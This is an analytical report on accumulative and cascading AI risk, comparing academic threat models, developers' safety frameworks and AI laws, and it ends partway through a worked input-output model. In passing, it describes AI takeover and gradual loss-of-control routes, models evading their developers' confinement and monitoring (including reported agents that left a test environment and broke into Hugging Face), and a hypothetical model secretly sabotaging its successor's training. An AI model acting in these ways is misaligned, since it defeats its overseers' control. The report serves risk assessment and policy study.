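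Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the conventional view the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event either kills everyone or does damage that humanity can never repair. In Nick Bostrom's example, a superintelligent system has the sole goal of making paperclips, so it kills the people who might switch it off and turns everything within reach into paperclips.

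Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, has four steps:

1. Many AI systems cause moderate disruptions in different parts of society.
2. The disruptions spread through the links between the economy, politics and the military, and amplify one another.
3. Society gradually loses its capacity to correct itself.
4. A modest shock then sets off a collapse from which society cannot recover.

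Climate change works in a similar way, since each emission of greenhouse gas does little harm but the total could do irreversible damage.

The two hypotheses require different assessments. A developer worried about a decisive event can test each new model for the abilities it would need to take over. Under the accumulative hypothesis, the danger could grow even if every model passed that test, because it comes from how many institutions use AI and how those institutions depend on each other.

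Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that a technical limit keeping AI below superintelligence would remove the danger if only a superintelligent system could destroy humanity, but not if the danger came from the widespread use of weaker systems. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose work Vredenburgh was criticising, reply that their account allows for this, because AI that could destroy humanity over centuries would not count as having stopped at a safe level. They also point out that the speed of a catastrophe does not determine its outcome. A sudden nuclear war could leave survivors living at subsistence level, while AI systems could gather power slowly and then kill everyone at once.

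### Bales's three claims

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes three assumptions about the coming decades. First, power remains spread among many governments, companies and other institutions, so none can safely defy the others if they unite against it. Second, change is rapid, but people can keep up with it, at least with the help of AI tools. Third, AI agents become common, but none resembles the insatiable paperclip maker of the well-known thought experiment. Bales also expects AI to become much more capable and widely used.

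These assumptions exclude the usual takeover story at the outset, so any remaining danger has to come from elsewhere. Bales does not argue that they are true. The model says what could follow if they are, and it has three claims:

1. AI causes several distinct harms.
2. The harms interact, so the total is much greater than the sum of what each would have done alone.
3. The total causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe.

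The second claim has the same form as the earlier example of two emergency departments that close together.

Bales aims only to show that each claim is plausible enough to deserve study, and compares this to how NASA looks for possible failures before a space mission. He leaves out most of the ways AI could help, such as strengthening defences against cyberattacks, because he wants to know how badly things could go.

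This is a reasonable way to search for dangers, but it does not yield a probability. Three claims can each be plausible while their combination is unlikely. If the first has a 20 percent chance of being true, and each of the others has a 20 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 percent. That would still be a large risk for a catastrophe of this size.

The blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) offers a stronger opinion. Its author guesses that if artificial general intelligence turns out badly, it will probably be through a "hot mess" in which many factors combine and no single cause stands out. This guess leaves open how likely a bad outcome is.

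### Do the harms interact, or only share a list?

The claim that AI will cause several harms is the easiest to defend. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power, and the argument requires only some of them to occur. When he finished the paper in February 2025, he called the hacking abilities of language models rudimentary. By December 2026, models had taken over a well-defended simulated company network on their own. The evidence for other harms is weaker. Bales notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far, and that new kinds of work could make a rise in unemployment temporary.

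Listing many harms does not show that they make each other worse. Kasirzadeh illustrates how they could interact with a scenario set in 2040. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and faked media have made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

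Kasirzadeh presents this as a thought experiment, so it can show how the harms might interact but not how strong the interaction would be. It also fits the hypothesis imperfectly. Under the hypothesis, a modest trigger is enough to cause collapse, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. Some of the harms would also weaken others, since a long blackout would shut down many of the surveillance systems and chatbots that had been causing harm.

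Kasirzadeh cites Buldyrev and colleagues' model of interdependent networks to argue more generally that small failures can bring down linked systems. Networks in that model do collapse abruptly, but in later simulations of power grids, linking networks often made them safer.

Bales relies less on particular pairs of harms. His main argument is that some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to anything else, and he describes four ways this could happen:

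- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Bales draws here on historical accounts by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and attention. At its peaks, Covid left Britain's health services with little spare capacity, and research on "disaster fatigue" suggests that a series of disasters can wear communities down.
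- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and so have less reason to use their influence to solve the underlying problems.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problems are.

The evidence for exhaustion is the most direct. It also fits the earlier evidence that closing an emergency department does more harm when neighbouring hospitals are already busy. For the other three, Bales offers historical parallels or reasoning about how people would behave, but AI may not have the same effects as earlier causes of inequality or distrust.

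Interactions can also reduce harm, as Bales acknowledges in his footnotes. A dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. Governments that use AI well could become more capable, and people who have lived through several AI crises could be more wary of a takeover. Bales sets these effects aside because he expects harmful interactions to dominate in the worst scenarios. That is almost true by definition, because a scenario dominated by helpful effects would not be among the worst. An assessor judging whether the total harm is likely to exceed the sum of the individual harms has to estimate both the harmful and the helpful interactions.

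### Why wouldn't societies adapt between shocks?

Disruptions accumulate only if society repairs too little of the damage before the next one. Suppose that a society's capacity to cope starts at 100 and that the society collapses if its capacity falls below 50. Each shock removes 10 points. Before the next shock, the society regains a fraction r of whatever capacity it is missing. After many shocks, the shortfall just after each one approaches:

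10 / r

| Share of missing capacity regained between shocks | Effect of repeated shocks |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | Capacity never falls below 80 |
| 25 percent | Capacity never falls below 60 |
| 15 percent | The society collapses at the ninth shock |
| 10 percent | The society collapses at the seventh shock |

The shock that causes the collapse is no larger than the ones before it, so a modest trigger could have an enormous effect. But a society that regains at least a fifth of its missing capacity after each shock can withstand shocks of this size indefinitely. Bales's four mechanisms would be dangerous mainly because they could reduce a society's recovery below that level.

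Nobody has measured this share for a real society. Kasirzadeh says that researchers still need ways to identify critical thresholds and to model how different feedback loops combine. Some object that the hypothesis is too complex to use, but Kasirzadeh argues that the complexity is realistic and could guide monitoring. That is a good reason to collect data, but until someone does, an assessor can make little use of the hypothesis to tell whether a society is weakening or coping.

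In the most detailed published criticism, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes only feedback that makes harm worse. It leaves out feedback that would slow the harm as people adapt by organising, striking, voting and changing the rules. For example, English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after a strike in 2023. Jedlička also thinks that the European Union may absorb job losses better than the United States because it protects workers more strongly.

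This criticism is partly right. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and the 2040 scenario has plenty of protest, but none of it succeeds. When citizens resist surveillance, for example, governments respond by increasing it.

History has examples of both outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to a different critic, say they know of no good example of a society that permanently banned automation in a whole field because of labour unrest, though they mention a small exception in New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Societies can also adapt without a ban, as Germany did when it lost Russian gas. Jedlička also expects some of the resistance to AI to be violent, which could add to the harm. He warns against survivorship bias, since societies that have usually corrected themselves in the past may not do so with AI.

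Vredenburgh gives a more specific reason why adaptation might fail. Before the financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual shortfalls did not lead to stricter rules, and the system seemed robust until it reached a tipping point. Similarly, a society could learn little from small AI failures if a backup were always available, even as everyone came to depend on the same few backups. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which uses "accumulative" more narrowly for harm that builds up through everyday use, adds that such harm attracts less attention than a single dramatic event.

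Rules that require caution may not help either. Roughly, the precautionary principle is that decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that each decision to deploy another AI system may add too little risk to trigger the principle, even if the decisions together add a great deal. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this describes politics, but reply that an ideal decision-maker would also count how each year of development makes later development harder to prevent, and would at some point have to stop it.

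### From severe to unrecoverable

Even a society that failed to adapt might recover after a collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki separate four steps that an argument for existential catastrophe must establish: a failure causes serious harm, the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence. People live in many places and circumstances, so a financial collapse or a regional war would not by itself kill everyone. Recovery also requires only enough capacity for a viable future, which need not include rebuilding today's institutions.

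Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, as Covid showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But those economies and supply chains recovered, so Covid is better evidence that a disruption can reach the whole world than that the damage can be permanent. The financial crisis, Vredenburgh's main example of accumulated fragility, has the same limitation, because the financial system recovered too.

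A connected world could be harder to rebuild if every region lost the same essential supplies and skills at once. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with wars and a breakdown of international cooperation, which would slow recovery, but it does not explain why the world would never recover. Jedlička's point about differences between countries also applies, since places that had adopted AI more slowly might keep functioning and help the others.

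Bales has a better answer to the question of permanence, because his outcomes involve somebody or something that keeps the damage in place. He describes three routes:

| Route | How interacting harms lead there | What could make it permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | A few people, companies or countries get most of AI's benefits while weakened institutions fail to stop them | Surveillance and automated armies protect those in power |
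| Loss of control to many AI systems | Organisations hand decisions to AI because those that refuse cannot compete | Anyone who withdraws falls behind, and people lose the skills to take over |
| AI takeover | AI systems already hold much of the power, and a divided society does not notice or resist | The systems prevent people from regaining control |

The second route resembles the account in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues. AI systems could pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of things people care about more, such as their wellbeing, and no single system would have to rebel. *Gradual Disempowerment* traces the idea of a slow catastrophe to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom described a gradual erosion of humanity's potential or core values.

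The third route makes the contrast with decisive events less clear, because a takeover could come at the end of a long decline. Bales argues that a takeover that would fail against a healthy society might succeed against one already in crisis. He does not offer this as an independent argument that a takeover will happen.

All three routes depart from Bales's initial assumptions, particularly that power stays widely spread. He says this is legitimate because the assumptions describe only the starting point. The argument also contains a tension, since interacting harms are supposed to weaken states, but a dictatorship with total surveillance needs a strong state. Bales suggests that some states could weaken while others grew stronger, or that a weak state could fall to a coup and then grow powerful. Both are possible, but each adds another step without direct evidence.

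### One chain, link by link

Suppose criminals use AI to shut down a region's hospital computers three times in a year. During each attack, fake messages from health officials circulate online. When a dangerous epidemic arrives, many residents ignore the real officials, exhausted hospital staff cannot cope, and the epidemic spreads to other countries.

| Link | Support | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes serious cyberattacks easier | Tests on simulated networks, and a criminal campaign that used AI agents to steal credentials | Evidence |
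| Cyberattacks disrupt hospitals | The WannaCry attack of 2017 cost Britain's health service £92 million, according to Bales; ransomware in San Diego crowded nearby emergency departments | Evidence, from attacks before today's AI |
| Repeated attacks and fake messages destroy trust in officials | Reasoning about how disinformation affects people | Mostly conjecture |
| Exhaustion weakens the emergency response | British hospitals during Covid | Evidence for overload, but not from AI harms |
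| Distrust weakens the emergency response | Reasoning about how people reach agreement | Conjecture in this chain |
| A failed response leads to a worldwide collapse | Scenarios such as Kasirzadeh's | Conjecture |
| The collapse becomes permanent | Arguments about connection and entrenched power | Conjecture |

Whether interacting harms add up to a catastrophe depends on how large each effect is, as well as whether it occurs. WannaCry was disruptive, but it cost the health service £92 million, less than a thousandth of its annual budget. Attacks would have to be far more frequent or severe to exhaust that budget.

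A low probability for this chain would not make the whole model improbable, because AI harms could combine in many other ways. But every route requires a severe collapse to become permanent. If any severe collapse has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so, the total probability of a permanent collapse cannot exceed 1 percent, however many routes there are. Changing that limit would take evidence about recovery, not better evidence about cyberattacks or disinformation. Useful evidence would include how long regions could feed themselves without electronic payments, or whether governments could take back decisions they had given to AI.

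The earlier failures in a cascade matter even to an assessor who is not concerned with existential catastrophe. An epidemic that killed a million people because hospitals and officials could no longer respond would be a severe failure, even if every country later recovered. An assessor who studied cyberattacks, disinformation and epidemics separately could miss it.

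## What AI developers' thresholds and AI laws count

AI developers mostly assess severe risks one category at a time, so a chain that ran from a cyberattack through disinformation to an epidemic would have no obvious place in their frontier safety frameworks. But the same frameworks also contain some much broader language, as do some of the AI laws that developers now have to follow. These documents define severe risk in very different ways, and the definitions determine whether a harm that spreads would count.

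To compare these thresholds and laws, suppose a developer updates a widely used model and accidentally introduces a subtle fault. For a month, organisations in eight sectors act on the model's wrong answers. Hospitals order the wrong supplies, lenders misprice loans, and freight companies send goods to the wrong ports. Each sector loses $200 million, for a total of $1.6 billion. Nobody dies, nobody uses the model for an attack, and the model does not resist its developer's control.

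### What the frameworks cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, covers what the company calls catastrophic risks. A footnote reserves the term for the gravest harms that AI could do. Its examples are existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and it gives no figure for deaths or financial losses. Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and one concerns AI that could automate the work of leading research teams.

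OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with AI laws, and sets a far lower threshold for harm. It covers any foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. When OpenAI (2026) published this framework in May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach.

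Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It gives no figure for severe harm. In April 2026, Google added a lower set of "tracked capability levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe.

| Framework | Hazard categories | Harm threshold | What the developer assesses | Effects beyond the initial harm |
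|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Existential threats, destabilised global systems; no figure | Each threat, then the overall risk from its models | Counts sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Each model's abilities, by category | Notes that hacking ability could undermine control of other risks |
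| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident | Each covered model, by category | Includes attacks on critical systems |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | "Severe" or "significant"; no figures | Each model, by capability level | Names "structural risks" as a route to severe harm |

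None of these definitions is limited to harm in one sector. OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars could include combined losses at banks, hospitals and water utilities. Its most serious biological threshold refers to a pathogen that could kill millions of people and "significantly disrupt public life". However, developers can still leave out particular routes by which harm spreads.

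### Links between hazards

Developers consider some ways one danger could worsen another. OpenAI warns that a model able to hack well and act by itself for long periods might get past the systems that confine and monitor it. OpenAI could then be unable to track any other risk. Something like this happened on a small scale in July 2026, when agents left OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

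Anthropic counts automated AI research as a threat partly because it could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. Google likewise describes the ability to speed up AI research as a risk factor that could lead to severe harm through misuse, misalignment or structural risks. The glossary of Google's framework does not define structural risks, but researchers generally use the term for harm from the way AI changes incentives and institutions, rather than from misuse or a model pursuing the wrong goal.

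These links all arise within AI development, where one dangerous ability produces another or weakens the safeguards against it. None of the thresholds covers links that arise in the rest of society, such as a cyberattack that closes hospitals during an epidemic. If a model fell just short of both the cyber and biological thresholds, its developer would have no rule for deciding whether the two abilities together were too dangerous.

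Anthropic counts the most remote consequences. Its threshold for misaligned systems covers sabotage that would lead to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". If a model secretly altered the training of its successor, an assessor who counted only the first effect might record no loss. Anthropic's definition also counts what the successor might do years later.

Anthropic also has to combine its findings in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report must assess each threat, give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic (2026) describes these reports on its policy's web page as quantifying risk across all its deployed models.

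The policy gives no method for combining the threats, and adding their probabilities would not measure how much worse the damage would be if two occurred together.

### Several developers

Anthropic's policy states that the overall risk depends on many developers. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced that commitment with plans for Anthropic and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

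This reasoning extends beyond a single developer, but it does not cover whether several companies' models could fail together. Anthropic could meet every requirement in the policy without finding out how often its models make the same mistakes as OpenAI's or Google's.

A developer can count less harm from its own model when it takes rivals' models into account. When Google decides whether to release a model that has reached a misuse threshold, it may consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. If they are, Google's release probably adds little risk.

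Suppose ten developers each offer a model, and each model independently has a 10 percent chance of giving a terrorist group the help it needs. The group then has a 65 percent chance of getting that help from at least one model. If any one developer withdrew its model, the chance would fall only to 61 percent. Each developer could truthfully report that its model added about 4 percentage points, and none would have to account for the combined 65 percent chance.

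Anthropic's policy has a partial remedy. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If comparisons with competitors play a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve the Risk Report.

The number of people who use a model gets less attention than its abilities. For models that have reached a capability level, Google considers the scope of a release when it assesses whether safeguards are adequate, and notes that a small private release may pose much less risk than a large public one. Google considers a model that has reached no capability level acceptable because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. The faulty model in the hypothetical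 case could pass this test both before and after its update.

### Fast harms and slow ones

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the clearest rules for choosing which dangers to track. An ability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable pathway from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach OpenAI's threshold.
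4. Net new: nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

The measurement requirement makes a cascade harder to include, because the damage depends on stocks, contracts and staff that a developer cannot test in a laboratory. The hypothetical fault might also fail the fourth criterion, because ordinary software could already disrupt many sectors at once, as the CrowdStrike update did in 2024.

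A slow harm meets the fifth criterion if nobody can stop it. For a cascade, the result depends on which event the assessor treats as the outcome. In the blackout of August 2003, customers lost power as soon as the grid collapsed, so the harm was immediate if the outcome was the collapse. If the outcome was the loss of the first power line, people had an hour and a feasible way to prevent the rest. An assessor who treats that loss as the outcome could exclude the blackout because somebody could have stopped it.

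Google considers how well society could defend itself or adapt when it decides how strongly to protect a model from theft. It recommends against very costly security for highly manipulative models, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it expects automated defences and "social adaptation" to reduce the need for stronger protection.

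Google's recommendation depends on a stated assumption about how people will respond, which earlier disruptions only partly support. Germany adapted to the loss of Russian gas, and website owners limited the damage from the PHP flaws in 2026. But NotPetya spread even though a patch for one of the flaws it exploited was already available.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that by then the company had paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold, and extended its monitoring to many more training runs and tests. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing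 power needed to run the monitored models.

Some of these measures limit how far a failure can cascade inside OpenAI. The company removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and redesigned its networks so that one compromised program could not by itself give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks. The August announcement did not add a hazard category or a harm threshold, or extend the analysis to failures among the company's customers. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working in September on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough.

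### California and New York count single incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A catastrophic risk under the Act has to meet three conditions:

- The model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property.
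- The harm arises from a single incident.
- The model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; has evaded its developer's or user's control; or, without meaningful human oversight, has carried out a cyberattack or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The eight-sector fault does not meet the third condition, because giving wrong answers is none of these things. Some of the losses might not meet the first condition either, because a court could decide that a lender's lost profit is not property damage.

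Suppose the model had instead carried out cyberattacks by itself, destroying $200 million of property in each of the eight sectors. Whether the losses met the threshold would then depend on whether the attacks were a single incident, and the Act has no rule for deciding this. A regulator could count them as one incident because one fault in one model caused them all, which would put the loss at $1.6 billion, above the $1 billion threshold. The developer could answer that there were eight incidents, with different victims on different days, each well below the threshold.

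Insurers have had to settle the same question. Contracts that protect insurers against natural disasters often contain an hours clause, which typically treats all the damage a storm does within 72 hours as one event. If the cyberattacks did their $1.6 billion of damage evenly over 30 days, a 72-hour clause would divide it into ten events of $160 million each. A clause that grouped losses by cause would treat it as one event. Either rule would be clearer than leaving the word undefined, but only grouping by cause would reliably count all the damage together when a fault does its damage over weeks.

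The Act's language is broader in that a model only has to contribute materially to the harm, so a developer cannot exclude a loss just because other companies' decisions made it worse. If a cyberattack on a power company ruined goods in a customer's cold store, the goods could plausibly count as property lost in the same incident.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. It would have let a regulator add up the losses from all eight sectors, but it too covered only weapons and conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators that brought it close to California's law. The amended Act,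 due to take effect in January 2027, adopts California's approach to catastrophic risk. This gives developers more uniform rules but removes the wording that would have made it easier to count scattered losses together.

### Europe counts harm that spreads

The European Union's AI Act covers a broader range of consequences. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to areas such as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them.

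The Act's introductory recitals, which guide its interpretation, go further, mentioning disruptions of critical sectors and the risk that one event could set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community. The definition of a serious incident also covers malfunctions that lead "directly or indirectly" to harms such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

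A cascade can therefore count under the Act, but only if the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. The eight-sector fault had a large impact because so many organisations used the model. A less advanced model with the same customers could have caused the same losses, so a developer could argue that the risk does not meet this condition. If the model was small enough, the Act's systemic-risk duties might not apply to its developer at all, a gap that Hacker and colleagues criticised.

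The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these definitions into voluntary steps that developers can take to show they comply. A developer that signs the safety chapter must look for several broad types of systemic risk, including risks to public safety and to society as a whole. It should consider, among other features, whether a risk compounds or cascades. It must also always assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

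For every systemic risk it identifies, the developer must write scenarios, collect evidence, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. The eight-sector fault is not one of the four named risks, so it gets this treatment only if the developer's own open-ended search identifies it. A thorough search could add a category for widespread errors in critical services. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the Code, lists only the four named risks, and Google's four categories are very similar. Neither company's search has produced a published category for failures that spread through many sectors.

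The named list has had more effect. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracked. Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticised the new version for applying only to named and measurable dangers, and a second posting of the review called OpenAI's explanation for dropping persuasion unconvincing. Thirteen months later, OpenAI put this diffuse social harm back on its list, as harmful manipulation, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. The harm was no easier to assess. OpenAI called its approach exploratory, set no severity levels for the category, and argued that monitoring after release might deal with the danger better than tests before release.

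### The eight losses under each text

| Text | Does the $1.6 billion loss count? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | The loss would not destabilise global systems, and the fault matches none of the four thresholds |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | No | The loss is less than 1 percent of $200 billion |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Probably not | The total exceeds $1 billion, but an ordinary fault does not fit the four categories |
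| Google | Probably not | The fault does not depend on any of the listed abilities |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | No | Wrong answers are not one of the listed kinds of conduct |
| EU AI Act | Possibly | The harm spreads widely, but it may not be specific to the most advanced capabilities |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if the developer identifies it as systemic | It is not one of the four named risks |

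The developers are entitled to exclude this loss from documents about catastrophes. It is about 30% of the direct loss that Parametrix estimated for large American companies after the CrowdStrike update, and few people would call that larger loss a catastrophe. Anthropic and Google both say they address lesser risks through other policies.

Suppose that the same kind of fault cost each sector $40 billion, for a total of $320 billion. The loss would now be severe by the standard of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, but it would fall outside all three tracked categories because it involved no weapon, hacking or self-improvement. It would also involve none of the conduct listed in California's law. Both lists of hazards would exclude the loss regardless of its size or the number of sectors it reached.

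Splitting the loss between sectors makes much less difference. None of the texts sets a separate threshold for each sector, and the result under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and California's law would be the same if one sector had lost the whole $320 billion in an afternoon. The criticism that developers assume containment is therefore strongest for the boundary around each type of hazard, fairly strong for the one around each model, and weak for the one around each sector. California's single-incident rule adds a boundary in time, which matters only for harms that already involve the conduct listed in the law.

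### Should developers have to assess cascades?

The best reason for keeping the present approach is that a developer can test a model's abilities before anyone outside the company uses it. Testers can ask a model to break into a simulated network and see whether it succeeds. OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the most serious cyber threshold, and immediately tightened its monitoring of the model. Forecasting how an attack might spread between sectors would have taken longer and given less certain results.

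Preventing the first failure also prevents everything that would have followed from it. A safeguard that stops nine out of ten attacks reduces the expected damage by 90 percent, whether each attack would have affected one company or a thousand, provided the attacks it misses are on average as damaging as the ones it stops. A developer that already intends to use the safeguard gains little from knowing how far the damage would have spread.

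Developers also know little about their customers' dependencies. A developer may sell access to a model through a cloud provider to a software firm, whose product a hospital uses to order supplies. The developer may not know that the hospital uses its model, let alone which other suppliers the hospital could call. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download may not even know who its direct users are.

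A duty on developers to assess every consequence could also lead other organizations to take less responsibility for their own safeguards. If the developer had to answer for delayed operations at the hospital, the hospital might see less need to keep staff who could order supplies by hand. A very broad risk category might never trigger a decision, because some harm would always fit it and no test would show when that harm had become unacceptable. OpenAI sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and Anthropic says it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important.

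These are good arguments against asking developers to predict whole cascades, but they don't justify ignoring the total damage, which affects how much a developer should spend on prevention. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year of an attack that would directly cost its victims $300 million. A safeguard that would stop nine in ten such attacks costs $50 million a year. Counting only the direct loss, the safeguard prevents an average of $27 million of damage a year and is not worth buying. If losses passed on to other firms bring the total to four times the direct loss, much as happened to profits after NotPetya, the safeguard prevents an average of $108 million a year and is well worth buying. Counting those losses would also raise the damage from the attack to $1.2 billion, putting it above a $1 billion threshold.

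A developer can recognise a common cause without knowing every customer's suppliers. It usually knows how many requests each version of its model handles, which data centres run that version, and when it plans to replace it. It can measure whether a new version makes different mistakes from the old one, and release an update to a small share of customers first. In the hypothetical case, these steps could have revealed the fault before it reached all eight sectors. OpenAI already lists market analysis and monitoring after release among the evidence it uses, and Google considers the scope of a release once a model has reached a threshold.

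Independent reviewers have found that AI developers are weak at looking for dangers they have not already named. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The most common gaps included having no systematic search for unknown risks and no numerical limits on acceptable risk. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so every company could have raised its score by adopting practices that others already used.

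Those scores predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks, and a company's staff can work carefully even if its framework scores badly. The finding is still relevant to the main argument for testing abilities. Tests can show whether a model has crossed a threshold that somebody has thought to set, but the eight-sector fault crosses none of them.

The concern about blurred responsibility is easier to address if each party assesses what it can see. A developer can estimate how many customers would receive the same fault and how quickly it could withdraw an update. A hospital can measure how long it could work without the model. Neither can add up the losses across the economy, so a public authority would have to do that, as financial supervisors have begun to do for technology companies that many banks use. In the hypothetical case, eight sector regulators could each receive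 an accurate report of a $200 million loss, but none would be responsible for noticing that the same update had caused all eight losses.

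## Models that calculate how a disruption spreads

A public authority that noticed all eight losses would still have to work out how far each one would spread. The bank clearing model calculates how far losses spread through unpaid debts, and the theory of interdependent networks does something similar for power and communications. Other models cover whole economies, and range from a few equations to simulations of almost a million firms. Insurers instead estimate how many of their policyholders one event could hit.

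### An equation for lost function

The economist Wassily Leontief won a Nobel Prize for input-output analysis, which starts from a table of how much each sector buys from every other sector. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted it to study failures. Their inoperability input-output model tracks how much of its normal function each sector has lost, from 0 for a sector that works normally to 1 for one that has stopped:

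q = Aq + c

Here c is the direct loss in each sector, q is the total loss once the effects have spread, and A is a table of dependencies. If the entry for finance's dependence on AI services is 0.4, finance loses 0.4 percent of its function for every 1 percent that AI services lose.

Suppose that AI services depend on power (0.5), finance depends on AI services (0.4) and power (0.3), and power depends on AI services (0.1). These coefficients are invented. If a fault stops 20 percent of AI services, the losses spread as follows:

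| Percent of function lost | AI services | Finance | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| First round of effects | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Second round | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Third round | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All later rounds | 0.05 | 0.05 | Less than 0.01 |
| Total | 21.1 | 9.1 | 2.1 |

An analyst can get the totals in one step by rearranging the equation, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere):

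q = (I − A)⁻¹c

The analyst can use the same formula to compare failures. If 20 percent of power failed instead, finance would lose about 10.5 percent of its function. Finance depends more on AI services than on power in this example, but it loses more function when power fails, because the power failure also disrupts the AI services that finance uses.

The results depend heavily on the coefficients, especially those that form a loop. In the next table, only power's dependence on AI services varies, and the direct loss stays at 20 percent of AI services.

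| Power's dependence on AI services | Loss in AI services | Loss in finance | Loss in power |
|---|---|---|---|
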